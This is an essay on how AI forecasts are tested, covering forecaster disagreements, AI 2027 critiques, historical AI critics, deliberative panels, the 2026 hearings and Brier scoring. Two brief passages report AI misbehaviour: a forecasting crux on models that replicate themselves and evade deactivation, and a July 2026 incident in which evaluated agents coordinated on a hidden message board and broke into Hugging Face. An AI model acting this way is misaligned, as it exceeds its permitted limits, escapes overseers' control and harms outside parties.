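Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, became more optimistic, the concerned group's estimate could fall from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic would ignore them. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, said that if these researchers could not convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them when they changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is less likely to be tribal loyalty than an expectation that trusted peers change their minds only for good reasons.

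The choice of judge also mattered. Another question was whether experts chosen by the concerned group would decide that there was an agreed theoretical solution to the alignment problem. A yes would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2 per cent and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. On a different question, a concerned participant complained that his answers were almost meaningless because they depended so heavily on who was judging.

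Faster American growth would not have changed the median participant's forecast of catastrophe in either camp. Participants disagreed about a much larger boom, in which the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

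### Measuring what a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues separately measured two ways a crux can matter. Its answer could change one person's mind, or it could bring two people's views closer together.

*Value of information* is the amount by which an answer would move one person's forecast, averaged over the possible answers. Suppose her forecast is *p* now and would be *q* after a given answer. The size of that move is:

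D = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of information is then:

P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

An event that would greatly alarm someone can still have a low value if she thinks it almost certainly won't happen. To make the results easier to read, Rosenberg and colleagues divided each value by the value of asking an oracle whether AI would cause a catastrophe. They used logarithms because otherwise a sceptic's move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would count for almost nothing.

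*Value of discrimination* is how much an answer would narrow the disagreement between two people, on average. It is negative if the answer would probably widen their disagreement.

The strongest crux for bringing the camps together was the one about METR, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Here are the forecasts of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, the pair whom the report uses as its worked example:

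| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

According to the formula, Yael would get about 1.4 per cent as much value from the answer as from an oracle's. Blake, who would hardly react to either answer, would get about 0.01 per cent as much.

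To calculate the average gap afterwards, we need a single probability for yes, although the two disagree about it. Rosenberg and colleagues combined 15 and 31.5 per cent by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17 per cent:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7

The gap would shrink by about one point, or between 4 and 5 per cent. The report gives 5.35 per cent because its official measure of disagreement is also logarithmic. (It also prints an expected gap of 21.48 points, which seems to come from taking 5.35 per cent off the original gap.)

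Nearly all the convergence predicted with the combined probability comes from Blake's belief that the dangerous abilities will probably not appear and that Yael will then become less worried. The expected gap is 20.9 points using Blake's 15 per cent probability that they will appear, but 22.7 points, exactly what it is now, using Yael's 31.5 per cent. Yael therefore doesn't expect the crux to bring them together at all. Her expected gap has to stay roughly the same, because if a consistent forecaster expected her forecast to fall on average, she would lower it today.

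If the answer were yes, this pair would disagree more, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake would not. Participants also disagreed about what a yes would mean. James, a sceptic, pointed out that the models might barely pass, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some of the concerned group would feel safer, because a yes would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. Even so, this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting both versions of the question, and for one pair it would settle about 23 per cent of the disagreement.

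The answer to the question about the five alignment researchers would probably widen the gap between the camps. Both expected it to be no, which would make the concerned group more worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not react to either result.

### Explanations for the lack of movement

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the camps had simply failed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other had used. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. This may not mean much, since the report quotes only one concerned participant, Yael, as making that argument. The researchers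 also acknowledge that people can list an argument without seeing why someone finds it convincing.

Different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of the disagreement. No single question accounted for more than about 5 to 10 per cent of it, though nobody asked the forecasters how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Probability theory also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change her mind. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will one day put the risk above 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent.

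The two camps' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 per cent chance. They differed mainly over timing, with the concerned group expecting AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. Sceptics argued that many important tasks might still need people, that robots would probably lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

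These dates reflected different ideas about how the world works. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after people arrived. This group was also readier to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while sceptics wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous first.

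### What the authors of two rival forecasts agree on

A smaller collaboration in 2025 involved people whose disagreement was much more public. *AI 2027*, which predicted very rapid change, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicted slow diffusion, both came out in April of that year. At a two-day workshop in July, authors from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought them together, drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

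Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. All five authors expected it would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought early 2029 would look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automated one task, people would move to another, and industries would hand over work gradually as they came to trust the systems.

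They also thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They all wanted outside audits, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, and none would let today's AI control critical systems.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted the 2029 prediction "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect it any time soon, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They doubt that a laboratory could build strong AGI by itself, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates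 AI research.

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. "Possible" and "none of us would be that surprised" give no probability, so a flawless AI travel agent in 2028 would not prove any of them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology, but this follows almost directly from the definition. The prediction that people will still do most jobs in early 2029 is much firmer, and more useful to anyone planning for the labour market.

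Opponents can also agree and be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Both dates were at least five years too late. If capabilities again arrive earlier than forecast, everyone who signed the statement could be wrong.

The authors said they were working on measurements that would show sooner which future was coming. A reader of the Asterisk statement asked Kokotajlo and his co-authors whether it would be enough to start the acceleration they expect if, by 2027, AI did 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks in AI research while people still supplied the new ideas. A clear answer would give both sides something to look for before 2029.

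### Checking the model behind a forecast

People who disagree with a forecast can also examine the calculation behind it. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, did this for *AI 2027* in the post *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the scenario's models projected the length of tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, up to the point where AI could replace the best programmers. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the doubling before.

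The critic pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months, the next 5.4 and the next 4.86, all the infinitely many doublings together take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. The forecast then depends little on evidence about what AI can do today. If AI can do one-hour tasks now, reaching 1,024-hour tasks requires ten doublings, which take 39 months on the accelerating curve and 60 months if every doubling takes six. If AI can do only 3.5-second tasks now, about a thousand times shorter, steady doubling takes another 60 months, but the accelerating curve takes only 14 more.

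Lifland replied in detail, accepting some of the criticisms and making corrections, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that if AI will one day handle tasks of any length as well as people do, the length it can handle must become infinite at some point, and steady doubling would never make it infinite. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it does not establish how much. The rate is a guess, and if each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last instead of 10, the curve in the example would reach infinity after ten years instead of five. By November 2025, the three authors had moved their median dates two to four years later than in April because of events and improvements to the model.

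The critic could find these problems because the authors had published their method. Sarma and colleagues want any model that influences policy or investment to get such checks routinely, as climate models and economic projections do. They propose that independent teams challenge a model's core assumptions, publish how its results change when those assumptions change, and compare its predictions with events. Universities, governments and civil society groups would share the work so that it did not depend on one institution.

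The proposal is sensible, and the accelerating curve shows how much a simple test of one assumption can reveal. But it would have helped little with the 2023 study, where most participants had no model to test and some called their own numbers rough guesses. Stress-testing also favours forecasters who hide their reasoning, unless readers learn to trust an unpublished model less than a published one with known faults.

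### How much a lasting disagreement can tell us

Academics who try adversarial collaboration seem to change their minds more often than the AI forecasters did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the academics had new experimental results to respond to, while the forecasters had to argue about the year 2100 with the evidence available in spring 2023. The institute had also chosen the forecasters because they disagreed strongly, and people with extreme and settled views are probably harder to persuade.

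One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, not because it preferred such arguments. Another agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was a very bad sign. The point about long arguments is fair, but superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on political questions that were settled within a year or two, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Their refusal to change their minds is evidence against the concerned group's case, but weaker evidence than it would be on a subject where they had a good record.

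The study makes it much harder to believe that one more good explanation, or a few more hours of reading, would have settled the disagreement. The failure to agree doesn't mean that both sides are equally reasonable, that either argued in bad faith, or that the truth lies in the middle. There is also more than one way to calculate a middle. Halfway between 0.12 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7 per cent, and nothing in the study shows which to prefer.

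A dispute about trainee accountants should be easier to resolve, because firms recruit every year and the executive and the economist can check their cruxes by 2028. People whose estimates stay far apart may still agree on what to do. Several sceptics in the 2023 study thought their own estimates were alarmingly high. One said governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance.

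## Testing insiders' forecasts in public

Most people hear an insider's prediction in an interview, an open letter or a hearing, and have to test it there, without spending eight weeks arguing over it with an opponent. They don't need to understand how a model works, because many of the claims in a social forecast are about other things.

Specialists can check forecasters' assumptions about their fields. An audit partner who hears that firms will halve their intake of trainees can point out that accountants in many countries must complete several years of supervised work before they qualify. A firm that stops training juniors in 2028 may therefore run short of qualified staff in 2031. When Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, hospital radiologists could have told him how much of their work was something other than reading scans.

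People who will live with an effect can say whether it matters and who bears it. A school-leaver who hopes to enter accountancy without a degree may care more about whether firms still hire trainees without degrees than about how many trainees they hire in total. She can tell the forecaster which of these to predict, even though she may be no better than anyone else at predicting either.

Officials with legal authority can demand figures from AI laboratories. If a laboratory says that AI does a quarter of its research, only they can require it to show how it measured that share.

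Anyone can put these questions to an insider:

1. What would we see, and by when, if the forecast were wrong?
2. How often have similar predictions come true?
3. What does the forecaster gain if people believe it, and who could stop them from publishing a different answer?
4. Which steps depend on people outside AI, and what do those people say?
5. Who would gain and who would lose, and has anyone asked them?
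6. Which unpublished figures does the forecast rest on, and who else has checked them?
7. What could happen in the next two years that would change the forecaster's mind?

Critics should have to answer them too, since the best-known early critics of AI also made forecasts.

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s and noticed that AI researchers expected computers to settle old philosophical problems within a few years. He spent the summer of 1965 at RAND and wrote *Alchemy and AI*, which compared the field to the attempt to turn base metals into gold. Paul Armer, who had hired him expecting an impartial critic, delayed the paper but then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

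Dreyfus thought researchers were extrapolating from easy early successes. Their programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and he argued that this approach relied on untested assumptions about the brain, the mind, knowledge and the world. One was that people could state everything they know in formal rules. He thought human skill was mostly "knowing how", an unconscious sense of what matters in a situation, which people get from having bodies, goals and a culture. For example, an experienced driver slows down on an icy road before she could state a rule for doing so.

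The researchers responded with contempt. Seymour Papert of MIT dismissed a third of the paper as gossip. Herbert Simon, whose predictions Dreyfus had attacked, called it garbage and resented seeing RAND's name on it. Dreyfus recalled that colleagues in AI didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who disagreed with Dreyfus but thought this treatment unprofessional, deliberately ate with him in public. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied more seriously that a machine might represent knowledge in symbols whether or not people do. This is a good reply to any argument that machines must copy the brain, but it doesn't show that symbols would be enough.

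Papert also arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and a program called Mac Hack. Dreyfus had written that no computer could yet play decent chess, and had gleefully reported a ten-year-old's victory over an older program, the leading one at the time. He lost to Mac Hack, and an association of computer scientists made fun of him in its bulletin. Dreyfus protested that he had not said computers would never play chess. The match showed that a program could beat one amateur, but it did little to test Simon's prediction that a computer would be world champion by 1967.

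Dreyfus was right about the dates. Chess took another thirty years, and machines with general intelligence did not appear in the 1970s. He was also largely right about the method. Roboticists rediscovered some of his ideas in the 1980s, and neural networks, which learn from examples, later succeeded at many tasks where hand-written rules had failed. In 2007 he said he had won and the other side had given up.

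Dreyfus was wrong about how far computers could go. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, without the intuition that Dreyfus associated with mastery. Systems that have never had a body now write essays and working software. His defenders can reply that neural networks support his argument because they pick up something like know-how from examples. That is a reasonable reading, but these networks run on digital computers, so the failure of one method did not show a limit on what computers can do. Dreyfus also set no date or test for the limits he foresaw, which lets supporters move them to whatever computers still do badly.

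### Lighthill's report and the televised debate

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, for a personal review of AI, partly because of quarrels in the University of Edinburgh's large AI department. The council published his report in 1973 with comments by four other scientists.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He thought that "advanced automation", such as software that reads printed characters, and computer models of the brain and behaviour had both done well in narrow areas. But the work meant to connect them, above all building general-purpose robots, had in his view failed. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans, so methods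 that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones.

The published comments included real disagreement. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended the work Lighthill wanted to drop, describing it as basic research into intelligence. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI's main value lay in explaining the human mind, and suggested the name "cognitive science". Donald Michie, who led robotics research at Edinburgh, defended the field.

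On 9 May 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The BBC televised the debate, whose proposition was that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and spent much of their time looking for ways around it.

The British government then ended support for AI research at most universities. According to the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, it based that decision on Lighthill's report. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983.

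The debate did little to test anyone's forecast. The word "mirage" has no date attached, and the proposition didn't specify what a robot would have to do to refute it. The practical question was whether Britain should pay for this research now, and a council with a limited budget could reasonably refuse to fund a field that might succeed in forty years. Michie did have good evidence of what researchers expected from his 1972 survey, in which about four in ten computer scientists put machines with adult human intelligence more than 50 years away. The field as a whole had therefore promised much less than its most quoted members.

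In his report, Lighthill predicted that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work between these two areas. The first two predictions were roughly right. The third was wrong, even though the loss of British funding made it more likely to come true. Lighthill also noted that chess programs played no better than human amateurs, but Deep Blue became better than any human within those 25 years.

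### Votes before and after a debate

Modern debates often measure persuasion. On 22 June 2023, in one of Canada's Munk Debates, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed them. Beforehand, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds.

The opponents won the 2023 Munk debate on AI because they gained votes during it, which is how the format decides the winner. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, gives 4 and another account gives 6. The voting system reportedly broke down at the end, and the organisers collected the second vote by email. Differences between the people in the hall and the people who replied could easily account for a 3-point swing.

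Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing, which can't show how many people did so. If 20 people in every 100 had moved to the opponents' side and 17 had moved the other way, the swing would still be 3 points, although 37 had changed their minds.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 moved opinion in the other direction. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if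 companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change theirs. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People also became more confident, especially the newcomers.

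Kestin and Soares see the extra confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But a skilled advocate could produce the same pattern even if he were wrong, and newcomers would be the easiest to persuade because they know the fewest objections. To separate learning from persuasion, the organisers could have invited an equally skilled opponent the following week and surveyed the same people again. The audience was also unusual from the start, with a median estimate of about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

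### Panels of citizens

*DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how language models influence users' views, describes deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Past polls have found substantial changes in average opinion, and have also found gains in knowledge.

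Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 who did not deliberate. The control groups are useful because news about AI also changes people's minds. If support for a rule rose by 12 points among participants and 5 among the controls, deliberation would explain about 7 points of the rise.

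A citizens' assembly produces proposals instead of a second survey. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised one in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva and reports on it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for the assembly. A weighted random draw chose 40 of the volunteers, who met for four days in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI and the rest deliberating and drafting proposals.

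The participants made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, support for people changing careers, labels for human-made work and long-term research funding. They also wanted everyone to remain free to choose whether to use AI, and urged people to keep human friends. An engineer forecasting the effects of AI might well have overlooked friendship. The volunteers were more educated than the survey's respondents and less often on the political right, though the draw corrected some of this. The exercise would be worth repeating with a different host, since a university AI centre stands to gain from research funding.

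The proposals describe what these citizens want rather than what will happen, but the survey did include forecasts. About 34 per cent of respondents thought AI was likely to replace or deeply transform their own job or field within five years, and 39 per cent thought it unlikely. Because the survey came before the assembly, it can't show whether four days of deliberation made anyone's expectations more accurate.

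The choice of questions also limits what a panel can find. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and other companies worked with Stanford on a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who loses work to an agent without using one would find it hard to answer the question about value.

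Organisers could measure accuracy by adding dated questions to both surveys, such as whether a country's largest accountancy firms will recruit fewer trainees in two years. Suppose participants raise their estimate from 30 to 50 per cent while the control group stays at 30. Deliberation will have improved the forecast if recruitment falls and worsened it if not. One question is weak evidence, but with twenty, organisers could begin to tell whether deliberation improves people's forecasts as well as changing them.

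### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia at Anthropic, and Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI for METR. Executives also signed, including OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, though Silicon Canals notes that they signed as individuals, not for their companies.

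The statement warns that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It calls for action now to steer AI so that it complements people. Like Amodei in his warning about office jobs, the signatories did not have to commit to a probability. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that in a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

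John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the call for policymakers to act before they knew what they were doing. He was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and he blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the laureates who signed it, replied that AI needs redirecting because pursuing AGI is in effect an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. The executives building AGI who also signed presumably had other reasons.

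Cochrane has a point about the missing policy, but the statement also asks for research into the economics, which carries little risk of destroying an industry. The statement is better evidence that many economists now take the possibility seriously than that they agree on how likely it is. The organisers could have measured agreement by asking each signatory for a probability.

### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

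Two months later, a paper gave outsiders much more to test. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, alongside academics such as Bengio and Hinton.

Their argument is that better AI does more of the research, which produces still better AI. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The balance depends on a number called *r*, roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means a larger research workforce. In the simplest model, each doubling of total effort then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before:

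| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer |
| 1.0 | the same |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

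The paper acknowledges possible obstacles to an explosion from software alone. The limited evidence suggests that one cannot happen if experiments must keep growing in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may resist automation. The paper says that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

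The philosopher Toby Ord examined the mathematics of such models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He found that growth that approaches infinity on a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also argued that modellers had neglected how long it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next.

The section on society is much less exact. Chan and colleagues warn of disrupted labour markets, lost control over AI and weakened checks on power, but mostly say only that these "could" happen. Their most useful proposal for testing forecasts is mandatory reporting to governments and independent auditors. Companies would disclose how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. These figures would help outsiders estimate *r* and see whether experiments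 are a bottleneck. Researchers from the laboratories have some credibility when they ask for rules that would burden their employers, although those employers may also benefit from warnings that their products may soon be immensely powerful.

### Officials question the companies

New York's city council held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) reports that, according to Menin, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena.

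Menin concluded that none of the four companies could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", and called their answers "troubling at best". But the year before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Menin could have asked Anthropic's witness what counts as "really badly", when it might happen, and what evidence supports the estimate.

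Former insiders were more willing to make forecasts. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. His forecast has a condition and a rough probability, but no date. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, saw a "reasonably high chance" that the industry was building an adversary that might one day be more powerful than China. Daniel Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and slower development, as dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) also reported.

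A request for specific figures would have been harder to evade than a question about catastrophe. The council could have asked each company what share of its research was done by AI in September, how it measured that share, and whether it would report the share every quarter. Outsiders could eventually have compared the companies' forecasts with the results.

Congress has more power to compel answers, but its best-known hearing since then was about how Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported. Two days earlier, leaders of two House committees had questioned him in private. They then questioned Nvidia's general counsel separately, and lawmakers told reporters that the general counsel had contradicted Huang. A committee could test a forecast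 the same way, by separately asking a laboratory's chief executive and its head of research when they expect AI to do most of their research.

Federal oversight of AI development still depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. In September, the heads of leading AI companies and Donald Trump signed an accord that provides for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary. According to AP, Democrats will have a chance to pass binding rules when they take control of Congress in 2027, though Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

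### Critics who accept the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, has warned that critics can advertise the products they attack. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, he called this "criti-hype". A critic takes a company's claims about its technology at face value, but presents the technology as terrifying instead of wonderful. His examples included critics of social media who accepted that the platforms could control people's behaviour without asking how well this worked. He thought such criticism makes the company look powerful and distracts people from the harms its products already cause.

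Much of the public discussion in 2026 is open to this objection. The economists' statement begins with the laboratories' forecast that AI may become radically more powerful, and its other claims depend on that forecast. A council that asks four companies about the end of humanity implies that their products might cause it, and has less time to ask about the software landlords already use to choose tenants.

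But a warning can be true even if it flatters a company, and ignoring a true one can do harm. In 2025, people could easily have dismissed as hype a prediction that AI agents would escape from a test and attack another company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents did this during a security evaluation. Chan and colleagues describe how agents in a group of roughly 1,200, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated on a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident supports warnings that agents may act outside their instructions, but it is much weaker evidence for warnings of human extinction and no evidence for warnings of mass unemployment.

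Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". How long to wait depends on the cost of acting. If a reporting rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the rule is worth having if the yearly chance of that loss exceeds 1 per cent. Hype can distort this decision by making a 0.1 per cent chance look like 5 per cent, and reflexive scepticism can do the reverse.

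Critics can avoid both mistakes by testing the company's claim before arguing about its consequences. If a company says its software can do a trainee accountant's work, an accountants' union could test it on 200 old client files and have qualified accountants mark the results without knowing whether the software or a trainee produced them. If the software failed on half the files, the union would have a strong case against firms that planned to rely on it. If it did as well as the trainees, the union should start negotiating over their jobs.

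## Keeping score when a forecast can change its own outcome

Once events have settled a question, anyone can measure how far each forecast was from the result. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability, *f*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

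(*f* − *o*)²

If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.8 scores 0.64, and one who gave it 0.3 scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from summer 2024 in which superforecasters scored 0.096 and the median public forecast scored 0.121. Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, because easy questions improve everyone's score.

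The squaring rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *f*, she should expect a score of:

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She can't change the second term, so she does best by announcing what she believes, which makes the first term zero. This only works if the announcement doesn't change *p*.

### How many results it takes

Suppose the true chance of the event was 30 per cent, so the forecaster who said 0.3 was right. The event still happens three times in ten, and when it does, the forecaster who said 0.8 gets the better score. Over five independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster comes out ahead about 16 per cent of the time. That falls to 5 per cent over ten questions and 0.5 per cent over twenty.

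The questions have to be independent, but the AI questions in the 2022 tournament probably were not. Lee and colleagues report that some early studies of language models as forecasters concluded too much from small samples.

A forecaster who makes one large prediction can therefore help by also predicting the smaller steps that would lead to it. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6 per cent. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better if the company had made intermediate predictions too. Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs could be broken into yearly forecasts for law, accounting and software firms, which would produce a dozen results before 2030.

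Scores are of little use for rare catastrophes. If AI causes no extinction this century, a person who gave it a 0.1 per cent chance will score 0.000001 and a person who gave it a 3 per cent chance will score 0.0009, both of which are excellent scores. Nobody would be left to calculate the scores if AI did cause human extinction.

### Ranges that could not all be right

In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He wanted ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that the ranges for this question were so narrow, and overlapped so little, that at most half of the readers could be right whatever the answer.

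Researchers usually have to wait for the answers to check people's calibration, but here simple counting showed in advance that the readers were overconfident. Carlini saw this on every question, and he thinks it affects both people who expect general AI soon and people who think language models will never be useful.

In February 2025 he thought it was too early to grade the answers, the first of which fall due in 2027. But he noted that OpenAI's o3 model had probably already beaten at least 90 per cent of contestants. If so, any reader whose range stopped at 80 per cent was wrong within months of answering.

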